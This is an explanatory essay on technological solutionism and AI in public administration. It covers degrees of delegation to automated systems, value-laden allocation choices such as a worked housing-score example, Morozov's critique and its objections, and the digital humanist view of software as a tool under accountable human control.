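# Technological solutionism and AI in government: the case for keeping computational systems as tools under democratic control

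## Automated government and the two claims at issue

AI-based governance is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise on, make or carry out government decisions, such as who receives a benefit, what a house is worth for tax or where the police patrol. Public bodies have handed parts of this work to computers for decades, and people disagree about how much more they should hand over. Critics of technological solutionism object to the habit of recasting social and political questions as well-defined problems that a technology can solve. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the term. Many of these critics think computational systems should remain tools of people who answer for their decisions. Their opponents expect AI systems to handle some public matters better than politicians and officials do, so they would give the systems more authority.

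The term "AI" covers very different systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts them into five types. Hand-coded systems follow rules that programmers write out. Glass-box systems learn rules from data in a form that people can read, while black-box systems learn rules that even experts struggle to follow. General-purpose systems include the large language models behind chatbots, and agentic systems carry out tasks in several steps. A finding about a benefits calculator may not hold for a chatbot, yet 41% of the recent, highly cited papers examined in the study drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

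"AI governance" is also ambiguous, since it can mean government by means of AI or the regulation of AI by government. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes government through, with or by algorithms, in which the state uses software as a closely supervised tool, a partner to human planners or the main decision-maker, from government of algorithms, in which the state makes rules for the software. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires an assessment of a system's likely effects on rights, and the European Union's AI Act are examples of the latter. The dispute over solutionism concerns government by means of AI. Regulation is relevant to it as one way for a democracy to keep the state's own systems under control.

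### Degrees of delegation

A public body can delegate a little or a great deal to computational systems. At the low end, a system provides information. Staff in American state and local government, for example, use tools that transcribe audio and summarise policies (Roosevelt Institute, 2025). The official still has to work out what the material means for the person they are serving.

Some systems go further and recommend an outcome. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a matching tool for claims to Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. The tool suggests a profile, and an agent reviews the case and decides. According to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, the department recognises in its own risk assessment that agents may simply accept the suggestion. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to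 follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

The next kind of system decides subject to review. "Decides" here means only that the output takes effect without a person having to adopt it; whether a machine can decide in any fuller sense is disputed. Automatic passport gates at airports work this way. The gate compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph and opens if they match. A border officer watches a row of gates and can stop someone a gate has let through or admit someone it has turned away.

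When a system decides alone, no official looks at the case before the decision takes effect, though the decision may still be open to appeal. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied four areas of Danish administration and found that in three of them (sickness benefit, farm subsidies and property valuation) systems made 70–80% of decisions without an official intervening. Property valuation alone involves about 1.7 million decisions a year. The software gathers the data, applies the rules, notifies the citizen or firm and updates the records. If a case calls for discretion or essential data are missing, the system proposes next steps to an official, who carries them out and returns the case for further processing. In the fourth area, which deals with people returning to work after a long illness, officials handle every case themselves.

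At the far end, a system sets the rules or goals. Clear everyday examples are hard to find. Engineers usually choose the goal that traffic lights serve, such as the shortest average delay. A city would reach this degree if it let the software choose whether buses, cars or pedestrians should wait least. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) describes a system in which the people concerned build computer models of their own views and the models then vote on an allocation policy. This is a partial case because the software produces the rule from human opinions. A few governments have given an AI system a formal role in the state, which raises the question of how much the system actually decides.

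How much authority a system is formally given is a poor guide to how much influence it has. Homelessness services in more than a thousand North American communities have used the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that turns a household's answers into a vulnerability score. Caseworkers are supposed to use such scores in deciding who gets help. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) checked how well the scores in St. Louis predicted who received intensive housing support. The chance that a household with support had a higher score than one without it was 0.69 for single adults, 0.53 for families and 0.51 for young people, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Part of this is explained by vacancies, since support also depends on what housing is available. Still, a score with an official place in the procedure made little visible difference for two of the three groups, whereas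 the British department worries that a mere suggestion could in practice become the decision.

### What data can and cannot answer

Suppose a city has one flat free and three applicants. A woman who sleeps on a friend's sofa joined the list last spring and has lived in the city for a year. A couple with two children have waited nine years in a damp two-room flat. A hospital porter grew up in the district, looks after his father there and rents a room he can just afford. The housing office scores each household out of ten on need, time on the list and local ties, then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. In the table, the criterion that counts most has 60% of the weight and the other two have 20% each.

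| Applicant | Need | Waiting | Local ties | Total if need counts most | Total if waiting counts most | Total if ties count most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman on the sofa | 9 | 1 | 2 | **6.0** | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Couple with children | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5.0 | **7.0** | 5.0 |
| Hospital porter | 3 | 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 5.0 | **7.4** |

Each household ranks first under one set of weights, though the facts about the households are the same in every column. Equal weights are also a choice, since they tie the couple with the porter and put the woman last. The city faces a value-laden question, one on which people can agree about all the facts and still disagree about what to do.

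Data can help with much of this. A model can learn from past cases how likely each applicant is to become homeless within a year, and the city can later check whether the forecast was accurate. It can also calculate what each set of weights would lead to, such as how many families with young children the city would house, and those results might change some councillors' minds. But no later event will show whether waiting time should have counted for 60% of the total or 20%.

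Los Angeles County already makes forecasts of this kind. As the California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* explains, the Lab supplies a model that identifies residents at high risk of homelessness, and case managers then offer them cash and other support. Early figures in the Lab's *New Report* show that people in the programme were 71% less likely to enter a shelter or have contact with street outreach teams within 18 months than similar people who did not enrol. However, those who enrol may differ from those who do not, and the results of a randomised trial are not due until 2027. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that an earlier model from the Lab, covering all residents of the county, had a precision of 29%, meaning that 29 of every 100 people it flagged went on to become homeless as the records define it.

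County data capture homelessness mainly when people use county services, and many homeless people do not. Service use is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what we want to measure, as is a vulnerability score. Choosing a proxy is partly technical, because some measures track their target better than others, but it also requires deciding what the target is. "Need" in the housing table might mean danger to health, overcrowding, or the risk of ending up on the street.

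Institutions decide whom to help first in several ways. Das describes the main principles using a single quantity, *w*, for how well off a person is. Institutions that go by greatest need help whoever has the lowest *w* beforehand. Those that go by best outcome, as some selective schools do, choose whoever will have the highest *w* afterwards. Battlefield medicine goes by the largest increase in *w*, so it passes over both the lightly wounded and those beyond saving. Queues and lotteries ignore *w*. Das holds that none of these principles is best in all situations. In organ transplantation, for example, doctors commonly put sicker patients first even where treating healthier ones earlier might give better results overall, partly because people find it harmful to live in a society that could abandon them.

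Ordinary people split along similar lines. In an experiment reported in *Just Resource Allocation?* (Kube, Das and colleagues, 2022), participants chose which of two homeless households should get longer-term housing with support and which should get a place in an emergency shelter. Of the 179 participants given no goal, 94 consistently favoured the household more likely to do well and 67 the more vulnerable one. According to Pokharel and colleagues' summary of the study, seeing a computer's risk predictions strengthened participants' existing leanings and nudged the undecided towards the households with better prospects. The participants were online volunteers, not caseworkers, and their split does not prove that neither side is right, but the study does show that more information can deepen this sort of disagreement.

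### Two claims, and the gap between them

The critics make two claims. The negative claim is that technical tools cannot settle value-laden questions. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues write that no established science determines which goal a society should optimise for. The positive claim is that computational systems should therefore stay subordinate to accountable people, whom others can identify and call to answer for a decision. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) defends a version of this claim, arguing that algorithms should assist political decision-makers and not replace them, because in a democracy the final decision belongs to the people.

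The negative claim does not depend on how well a model performs. Pokharel and colleagues also asked two small language models to rank real households by vulnerability, and each model produced noticeably different rankings when they ran it twice on the same data. The correlation between runs was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. Those models date from 2024 and had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Even with a perfectly consistent model, the city would still have to choose between need, waiting time and local ties.

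The positive claim follows from the negative one only with a further premise. If no calculation can fix the weights, something else must, but it need not be the city council, since the city could draw lots. A critic has to add that only accountable people have the right to make such choices for everyone else. Political philosophers call this kind of right legitimacy. It differs from the quality of an authority's decisions, since a usurper may govern well. It also differs from public acceptance, since people can accept a ruler who has no right to rule or refuse to recognise one who does. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), however, uses the word mainly for authority that the public recognises as rightful.

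So a person can accept the negative claim and reject the positive one. They might say that when no ranking of the three households is uniquely correct, the city should at least want one that is quick, consistent and free of favouritism, and that a machine can supply this as well as a committee can. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) takes a related but more cautious view. Legislatures already delegate much to unelected agencies, and administrative law checks those agencies by requiring reasons, court review and public participation. The paper proposes similar conditions for AI systems that help govern AI, and would reserve matters such as critical risk thresholds for humans or for AIs under close human instruction. A city could apply the same conditions to housing, with no obvious obstacle.

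The positive claim can also stand by itself, even if the right weights exist and a machine has found them. The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference from knowing better to having the right to command. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) sets his argument beside that of Thomas Christiano, who holds that public institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. On either view, the woman on the sofa could accept that the machine is right and still deny that it may bind her. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) look for the most promising form of such an objection in a related debate, about who should choose the values that developers build into AI. They think a complaint about illegitimate coercion is more promising than one about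 illegitimate authority, provided that an AI system can really coerce its users. It is open to doubt whether a chatbot can, but a public decision has the force of law.

The main positions respond differently to the two claims. Critics of solutionism who take the tool view usually accept both. On this view, computational systems are instruments of human purposes and neither decide nor bear responsibility. Democratic theorists of Estlund's kind can defend the positive claim without taking a stand on the negative one. Supporters of conditional delegation can grant that values conflict and still let AI systems decide, within limits and under review. The boldest advocates of AI rule reject both claims, and they can draw on the older models of technocracy (rule by technical experts) and epistocracy (rule by those who know best, whatever their field). *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the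 Future of the Collective Will* (2025) treats deference to a supposedly superior machine as a new form of epistocracy, and objects that nobody would be able to challenge it.

Advocates of AI rule can draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legitimacy, which holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people to act on reasons that already apply to them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* points out that people need to assess the authority's track record, but don't need to understand its reasoning. A forecasting system could meet that test, since anyone can count how many of the people it flagged became homeless. A system that chose the weights would have no track record to assess until people had agreed on what counts as a good allocation, which is what the applicants disagree about.

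## Morozov's critique of technological solutionism

Evgeny Morozov made "solutionism" a common term of criticism in 2013, but the dispute behind it dates to the 1960s. American government laboratories that had built reactors and bombs were then looking for social problems to work on, and the director of one argued that technology could often do what persuasion and law could not.

### Weinberg's technological fix

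Alvin Weinberg was a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways their society finds unacceptable. Solving it means persuading each of them to behave differently, which he called social engineering and considered slow and unreliable. Solving a technological problem, he argued, takes far fewer decisions. For example, organising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg therefore looked for technological fixes, which would either remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes or make it easier to resolve.

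One of Weinberg's examples was the intra-uterine device, which a woman has to be persuaded to use only once, while the contraceptive pill requires motivation every day. Another was water in Southern California. Instead of urging households to use less, engineers could desalt seawater with cheap nuclear power, without taking anyone else's share. He expected huge nuclear desalting plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but that did not happen. He also credited the hydrogen bomb with a fragile peace, and he endorsed the campaigner Ralph Nader's view that safer cars would reduce road deaths faster than lessons in careful driving. Even Weinberg called some fixes fanciful, such as giving air conditioners to Black families in the Watts district of Los Angeles on the theory that riots go with hot weather.

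Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, describes Weinberg as hinting that engineers could eventually supplant social scientists and perhaps even lawmakers. Weinberg is more modest in his 1966 article, where he writes that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. Newberry, in *Technological Fix*, quotes him as saying that they "do not get to the heart of the problem". Weinberg is reporting his critics' view in that passage, but he then admits that they are right and that technology will never replace social engineering. He thinks technology widens the options and allows time for slower reforms.

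Weinberg doubted that Americans would have worried nearly as much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available as a neat solution. He counted this in technology's favour, because a crisp solution helps people to focus on a problem. Critics could reply that people may also focus on the problem that suits the solution and neglect others that matter more.

### Wicked problems and the limits of calculation

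Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, explained why social problems resist this treatment. They called problems such as a chess puzzle "tame", because stating the puzzle also defines what counts as solving it. A "wicked" problem, such as street crime, has no definitive statement. One person blames a shortage of police, another the number of guns and a third the lack of jobs, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. Whoever decides how to describe the problem therefore largely decides what to do about it.

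Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, added that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. They concluded that social policies cannot be meaningfully correct or false, and that it makes no sense to talk of optimal solutions without first imposing severe qualifications. Optimisation software depends on such qualifications. In the example of the free flat, the wicked part of the problem is choosing to give waiting time 60% of the weight, because once the city has done that, finding the top household is arithmetic.

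Rittel and Webber's claim that policies cannot be correct or false is too strong, because a single policy usually combines a goal with a forecast, and the forecast can be wrong. If a city adopts a training scheme because it expects employment to rise, and employment does not rise, anyone can recognise the mistake, whatever their values. The claim is more plausible when applied to the choice of goals.

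Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished between deciding and choosing. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book, explains that deciding is a computational activity that someone can ultimately program, while choosing is a product of judgment, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. A program can decide which of three households scores highest, but on Weizenbaum's account it cannot choose what should raise a household's score.

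In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even get some of them right, but he says that they "ought not be given such tasks". The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, wanted empirical evidence to play a significant part in assessing computers as decision-makers. Suppose a program set fairer sentences than judges do, by a standard that everyone accepted. Under Moor's approach, that would count in the program's favour, but Weizenbaum would still object.

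### How Morozov came to the word

Morozov had been calling the outlook he wanted to criticise "silicon mentality". In a May 2013 interview, *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, he told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll that he came across "solutionism" while reading about architecture and urban planning on a flight from Belarus to the United States. His book credits planners with the term and cites the urban designer Michael Dobbins, who complained that people reached for an answer before they had fully asked the questions.

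Other writers used the word "solutionism" before Morozov. World Wide Words' *Solutionism* (2013) traces it to a 1957 book by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, and notes that during the Troubles in Northern Ireland it was an insult for people who urged facile solutions. D. M. Fox came closest to Morozov's meaning in a 1963 passage on "technocratic solutionism", which described experts who look for a technical answer even when a problem comes from "conflicts about ideas, values and interests". The Dow Chemical Company registered the word as a trademark and used it in a cheerful advertising slogan.

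Morozov defines solutionism, in a passage Schüll quotes, as recasting complex social matters either as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions" or as self-evident processes that the right algorithm could easily optimise. Many later writers use the term more crudely, to mean the belief that technology can solve every problem. Hardly anyone believes that. Recasting social matters in the way Morozov describes is much more common, and people can do it while admitting that technology has limits.

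### The argument in four steps

Morozov's argument starts from the claim that a remedy also defines the problem. In the case of obesity, an app can count a person's steps and calories, but it cannot change how much sugar manufacturers put in food or how they advertise it. A health service that relies on the app in effect treats obesity as a failure of self-control, while a legislature that limits sugar treats it as a problem with what companies sell. Both can accept the same medical facts, yet they place the burden on different people. Schüll pointed out that apps for giving up smoking work in very different ways, some through rewards and others through nudges or gradual reduction. Morozov replied that he was happy to group them together if they drew attention away from laws, because they all regulate the citizen and leave the industry alone.

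This step needs evidence that the app displaces the law, since a government can have both. Morozov says food companies think printing calories on their products relieves them of the responsibility to cut back on sugar. That is plausible, but in the interview he offers no evidence that labels have delayed regulation anywhere. Records from millions of app users might even strengthen the case for a sugar tax.

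In *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Morozov (2013) suggests that some friction in communication is productive, that some hypocrisy in politics may be necessary, and that some imperfections of liberal democracy exist by design. One of his targets was LiquidFeedback, software that let members of Germany's Pirate Party vote on each proposal or pass their vote to someone they trusted on the subject. Such software clearly helps a party pass on its members' preferences, but parties also hold together people who disagree. Suppose one wing of a party wants rent control and the other wants more building. A vague promise of affordable housing keeps both wings in the party and leaves its leaders something to trade in coalition talks. A binding vote on every clause would make one wing lose each time and show rival parties exactly where the leaders could not compromise.

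The same vagueness and secrecy can also hide broken promises and bribes. So this step in the argument shows only that inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity can be useful, and that a reformer should find out what they do before removing them. Morozov accepts a similar limit. He told Schüll that he did not believe in a universal ethics of algorithms, because policing, finance and health involve different values and one has to know the particular case.

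He then turns to technology that makes wrongdoing impossible. His best example is Rosa Parks, who in 1955 refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. The driver called the police, and her arrest set off a boycott that lasted more than a year. A lawsuit by other Black women, some of whom police had also arrested, ended segregation on the city's buses. Morozov asks what would have happened on a "smart" bus that enforced the seating rule automatically. If the doors had stayed shut until the seating was in order, there would have been no refusal and no arrest. People could still have campaigned against the rule, but without the event that rallied them.

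When people can break a law, each breach forces others to respond. An officer may look away, a jury may acquit, and journalists may question whether the law should exist. These responses are worth protecting only where the law is open to serious dispute. A bank card that locks after three wrong codes prevents some thefts, and little is lost because the law against theft is not seriously disputed. Predictive policing, which uses crime records to decide where officers patrol, is a mixed case because it may target burglary in one district and minor drug offences in another. In a 2013 review of the book, the media scholar Alison Powell counted its treatment of predictive policing among the best parts.

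Finally, measured success can hide what the measure leaves out. Morozov's example is a rubbish bin with a camera in the lid that awards a household points for recycling. He told Schüll that to play well, you don't need to know why recycling is a good idea, only that earning points is good. If the scores rise for a year, the council can report success, but the points do not measure whether the household buys less packaging, whether manufacturers produce less of it, or what the family would do without the camera. Morozov argues that changing people's motives for civic behaviour may change the behaviour itself, so a family that sorted its rubbish from conviction might come to do it for points.

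Researchers could test that by removing the cameras and going through the bins, but Morozov has not done so. When Schüll asked whether he might closely study bin cameras and the people who use them, he said that somebody would have to, but it would not be him. He said that a book full of such studies would have lost breadth and readers.

Only some of the four steps depend on the technology being poor. A better app or a longer list of measurements would resolve some of the complaints about obesity and recycling, but the smart bus would produce worse results the more reliably it worked.

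### The quarrel over algorithmic regulation

Morozov's main opponent in these years was Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and investor. Morozov attacked him at length in the magazine *The Baffler* in the spring of 2013. Later that year, O'Reilly published an essay proposing "algorithmic regulation", which would steer behavior through constant feedback and rely less on detailed rules and inspectors.

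Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, set out the main elements of O'Reilly's proposal. The regulator must define a clear outcome, measure in real time whether it is being achieved, and adjust the rules in response. O'Reilly's example was Uber, where passengers rate their drivers, the company drops drivers with poor ratings, and service improves without an inspector. He thought that such data, combined with a reputation system, could do a better job than any amount of government regulation. Law would still set goals and limits in his scheme, and he wanted periodic checks on whether the algorithms were working as intended.

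Morozov answered O'Reilly in "The rise of data and the death of politics", published in *The Observer* in July 2014. He objected that O'Reilly's scheme starts from a clear outcome, whereas much of politics is an argument about which outcomes to want. He also complained that such systems manage effects and leave causes alone. One of his examples was the *redditometro*, an Italian tax tool that flags people whose spending is too high for the income they declare. It may catch a shopkeeper who hides some takings, but it does little about rich families whose advisers have moved their money into offshore schemes and who, by Morozov's account, are part of the reason the state is short of revenue.

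O'Reilly's model is hard to fault where people agree on the outcome and the data capture it. Spam filters, which he also cited, adapt to new tricks every day, faster than any legislature could. Ride-hailing is a less clear case, because ratings record what a passenger notices, such as a rude driver or a dirty car, but not the driver's pay or hours, or the effect of the extra cars on traffic. A city that replaced taxi regulation with ratings would put passengers' comfort ahead of those other interests, perhaps without anyone having proposed it.

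Cristianini and Scantamburlo define a "social machine" as an arrangement of people and technical parts that together perform a task none of them could easily perform alone. In one design, participants pursue their own aims while the system's rules channel their actions towards its overall goal. They don't need to know what that goal is, or even that they are taking part. Morozov's household with the camera in its bin is in much the same position. They also warn against assuming that the quantity such a machine maximises matches the public interest. Their main example is China's social credit scheme, in which a person can be blacklisted for conduct such as tax evasion and then lose access to high-speed trains or hotels.

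### Solutionism in AI ethics

By the late 2010s computer scientists had begun to apply the criticism to their own work on fairness. In "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues describe five traps for researchers who try to make a machine-learning system fair by working on the system alone. One of them, the "solutionism trap", is the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. Designers who begin with a model and then look for ways to improve it never compare it with using no model. They argue that the danger is greatest where people disagree about what fairness means or their idea of it is changing, because a model has to use a fixed definition.

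Morozov had made a similar complaint to Schüll in 2013. He said that lawyers and philosophers like to discuss how to build an ethical algorithm because it lets them avoid asking whether anyone should build it.

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, extends the charge of solutionism to ethics itself. After a series of scandals, technology companies and governments issued statements of ethical principles. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent documents on AI, of which 2 appeared in 2014 and 16 in 2018. He reports that the boards companies set up to apply such principles lacked the authority to veto a project. He uses the term "ethical solutionism" for the promotion of ethics principles and practices as the solution to problems that have social and economic causes. His main example is algorithmic fairness, where a developer adjusts a system to satisfy a narrow mathematical definition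 of fairness but the conditions that produced the unequal data do not change.

Green draws a parallel with the Asilomar conference in California in the 1970s, where molecular biologists who feared outside control of genetic engineering kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda. By his account, they redefined what remained as a technical matter that only biologists could credibly discuss. The case suggests that experts might recast a public question as a technical one, even when they know it is more than that, because they keep control of a problem that only they can solve.

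Critics have also used measurement. One scandal Green lists came from a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that an algorithm used in American criminal courts wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. The finding compares error rates, one of the narrow mathematical measures that Green distrusts as a remedy. It did not establish what courts should do, but it gave people outside the courts something to object to. Green wants to keep principles and toolkits, but to combine them with activism, policy changes and new engineering practices.

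Morozov returned to AI in "The AI We Deserve", an essay in *Boston Review* in December 2024. He spends less time there on the failings of particular products and asks what AI might have become if Cold War military funding had not shaped its aims. He contrasts design that starts from a fixed problem with a looser kind of intelligence, which he illustrates with an image from the engineer and novelist Hans Otto Storm of someone who picks up a stone and only then sees what it might be good for. Morozov also recalls Warren Brodey, a psychiatrist who experimented in the 1960s with responsive environments meant to enlarge people's abilities. As in 2013, Morozov objects to machines built around goals that someone else has already set, but he says more about what technology could do instead.

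Large language models complicate Morozov's critique. A scoring system requires a definition of need before it can rank anybody, but a chatbot can list five definitions and give arguments for each, so consulting a chatbot doesn't have to narrow a discussion at the outset. The discussion narrows when an agency uses the model to process ten thousand claims and must either tell it which definition to apply or let it apply whichever one its training makes most likely.

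### Objections to the charge

Schüll asked Morozov whether human beings are solutionist by nature. He agreed that solutionism is part of ordinary problem-solving and said that sensors, smartphones and social networks had made new kinds of solution possible. His answer explains why solutionism spread, but not how to tell a bad case from a good one. Without such a test, a critic can call nearly any invention solutionist, because every tool treats some aspect of a situation as the problem and ignores the rest.

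Morozov's own working habits show the difficulty. So that he can write, he locks his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timer, along with the screwdrivers that would let him open it. Schüll suggested that the safe was a perfect example of what he condemns, a device that leaves the individual to cope and draws attention away from the system. He conceded that one could call it a neoliberal approach, since it does nothing about the companies that make their services so hard to leave alone. He joked in his defence that he used the time saved to write criticism of solutions like his safe. That defence has some merit, but it does not give anyone else a way to judge a case.

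Another complaint concerns Morozov's evidence. He criticised the Quantified Self movement, whose members record their own sleep, diet or mood, for reducing life to numbers. Schüll had spent time with the movement and found members who told stories with their data and doubted their own methods. Morozov admitted that he had relied on the manifestos of the movement's leading figures and that this might be unfair. His admission weakens his claims about what self-tracking does to people, but not his criticism of the manifestos.

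Morozov's critique resembles older conservative arguments against reform, as some readers have noticed. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman catalogued three such arguments: reform will backfire, it will change nothing, or it will endanger something valuable that people already have. Morozov uses all three. He argues that calorie labels relieve the food industry of responsibility, that apps leave the causes of obesity untouched, and that automatic enforcement threatens civil disobedience. The resemblance does not refute him, because reforms sometimes do backfire and each of his claims depends on the facts of its case. He also often wants more reform than the people he criticises, such as laws on industry where they offer an app. Part of his argument is not on Hirschman's list, because he allows that a technology might achieve everything its makers promise and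 still settle a question the public had not yet decided.

Vaccines are a counterexample to any general suspicion of technological fixes. Vaccination ended smallpox without removing poverty or bad housing. A critic who accepts Morozov's argument can welcome it, because it served a goal that almost everyone shared. Whether a state may compel people to be vaccinated is a question of values, and parliaments and courts argued over it openly for two centuries.

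Nader's safer car, which Weinberg admired, fits both views. It spared the authorities from having to reform millions of drivers, as a technological fix should. But Congress also passed a law in 1966 that set safety standards for manufacturers, the kind of industry regulation that Morozov finds missing from the world of apps. A remedy can therefore be technical without being solutionist.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and progress, has tried to reclaim the word "solutionism". In "Why I'm a proud solutionist", published in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021, he agrees that it is wrong to think technology can fix every problem. Without that assumption, he argues, solutionism is the belief that problems are real but solvable. He contrasts solutionists with complacent optimists, who see no danger, and defeatist pessimists, who see no way out. He cites the chemist William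 Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat for lack of nitrogen fertiliser and called on chemists to find a new source, which they did within about fifteen years.

Crawford's defence works well against fatalism but less well against Morozov, whose complaint is about how a situation comes to be treated as one sort of problem rather than another. Crookes could ignore this question because his audience agreed that famine was bad and that more fertiliser would help to prevent it. The three households applying for one flat do not agree on what a good allocation would be. Building more flats would ease their conflict, and Crawford could fairly call that the solution to look for, but the city still has to put one household first until the flats are finished.

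### When the charge holds

These objections suggest a narrower version of the charge. A use of technology is solutionist when it builds in one answer to a question that people who agree on the facts still dispute, and makes that answer harder to notice, challenge or change. The second condition is needed because any law or budget also favours one answer over others, so favouring an answer cannot be the fault by itself.

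| Use of technology | Disputed question | Answer built in | Is the answer harder to challenge? | Does the charge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine | Hardly any about the goal | None | No | No |
| Morozov's safe | Who should deal with online distraction, users or companies? | Users | No, he goes on criticising the companies | No |
| Bin with a camera | Should households sort waste or industry produce less? | Households should sort | Yes, if the council treats points as proof of success | Depends on the council |
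| Smart bus in Montgomery | Should the seating rule exist? | Yes | Yes, since nobody can openly break the rule | Yes |
| Score for a city flat | What should count most? | The chosen weights | Only if the city hides them or cannot revise them | Depends on the city |

The table does not include effectiveness. A smart bus that enforced segregation perfectly would still be solutionist, while a vaccine that failed in trials would be disappointing but not solutionist. The test also does not determine whether a use of technology is right overall. A council might reasonably keep its bin cameras if they greatly reduced landfill, provided it did not use the scores to dismiss questions about packaging.

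A critic who calls a system solutionist should be able to name the alternative that is no longer being considered. In the case of the city flat, a reporter or an applicant could check whether councillors voted on the weights in public, with the alternatives in front of them. They could also check whether the woman on the sofa can find out that waiting time counted for 60%, and whether there is a meeting at which she can argue for less. If so, the score applies a political choice that the city has made openly. The same score is solutionism if the weights came with the software and the supplier treats them as a trade secret.

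## Digital humanism and the view of computers as tools

Digital humanism is a philosophical and political movement whose supporters want people to treat all software as a tool, including software that learns and holds conversations. A council uses its software this way when it votes on the weights in a housing score and defends them at a public meeting. *Digital Humanism* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2022), first published in German in 2018, is the fullest statement of the theory. Julian Nida-Rümelin is a philosopher and former German state minister for culture, and Nathalie Weidenfeld is a film theorist.

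Digital humanists welcome digital technology but reject what they call Silicon Valley ideology, the hope that ever smarter machines will let people overcome human limits. They would use online tools to support parliaments, but cite theorems about voting to argue against replacing them. They describe a computer as "far more complex than a shovel" but still a tool.

### From reasons to responsibility

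Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld start their argument from what responsibility requires. People can weigh the reasons for and against an action, reach a judgement and act on it. In their view, nothing settles this judgement before the person begins to deliberate, which is why the action belongs to the person and others may praise or blame them for it. They distinguish action from mere behaviour, such as birds pecking at grain.

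In their view, software has no reasons of its own because it has no desires, beliefs or intentions. Even when it gives the answer a thoughtful person would give, it only simulates deliberation. Adding chance to the program doesn't change this, since a random choice is unpredictable but not reasoned. Nor does learning, because engineers choose the training examples, define the right answers and judge when the system has learned enough. If a self-driving car swerves into a wall to avoid a child, people made that decision when they programmed it.

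Software therefore cannot be responsible for anything. Weizenbaum accepted that a program could decide, though not choose, while Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld hold that it can do neither. But somebody has decided what the software carries out, and calling the machine the decider helps hide that person's role.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld illustrate the danger with a case they describe as real. A customer agreed to plain liability insurance, but an employee entered a policy with extra cover. The insurer's software then activated the contract, took money from the customer's account and sent him letters for weeks. When he stopped the payments, it sent reminders and then threats of legal action. Everyone he spoke to agreed that there had been a mistake, but the process ended only when he reached someone who could intervene. The letters read as if someone had considered his case, but the company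 later admitted that nobody had. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld want companies to label letters that software writes and citizens to have a right to speak to a human being.

The customer's main problem was that nobody at the company had the job of listening to him, although a better program might have spotted the error. A company can create the same problem with human clerks.

### Why an optimiser cannot deliberate

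Many automated systems work by optimisation. The designer gives each possible outcome *o* a value *v(o)*, and the system estimates the probability *p(o|a)* that an action *a* will lead to it. The system then takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of *p(o|a)* × *v(o)* over all outcomes.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that no such criterion can replace moral deliberation, because many good reasons do not come from outcomes. A neighbour's request for help carrying a table is a reason to help her, even if she could manage just as well alone. A promise to return a book on Friday is a reason to return it then, even if nobody would suffer from a delay. Social roles also give people reasons to act, so a teacher owes her own pupils a kind of care that she does not owe another class, even if the children in that class need more help.

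Such reasons can conflict. If a fire breaks out in a school and a teacher's own child is in the next room, she has duties both as a teacher and as a mother, and Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think no formula can rank them. They do not think Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether everyone could act on the same principle, can replace judgement here either. They also appeal to rights to explain why doctors must try to save an injured motorcyclist even if his organs would save several other patients, since a gain to one person does not make up for the loss of another's life.

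A programmer could reply that the formula accepts any values. If a broken promise is given a value of minus 100, the machine will usually keep its promises. But it will also break its own promise whenever that stops two other people from breaking theirs, even though preventing other people's broken promises does not justify breaking one's own. The programmer can fix this by counting only the machine's own promises, and can make further fixes for requests, roles and rights. The formula might eventually match a good person's judgement in every case anyone has thought of, but the programmer would have had to make those judgements first to find the numbers. So the argument shows that someone has to do the deliberating, but not that a machine's answers must be worse than a person's.

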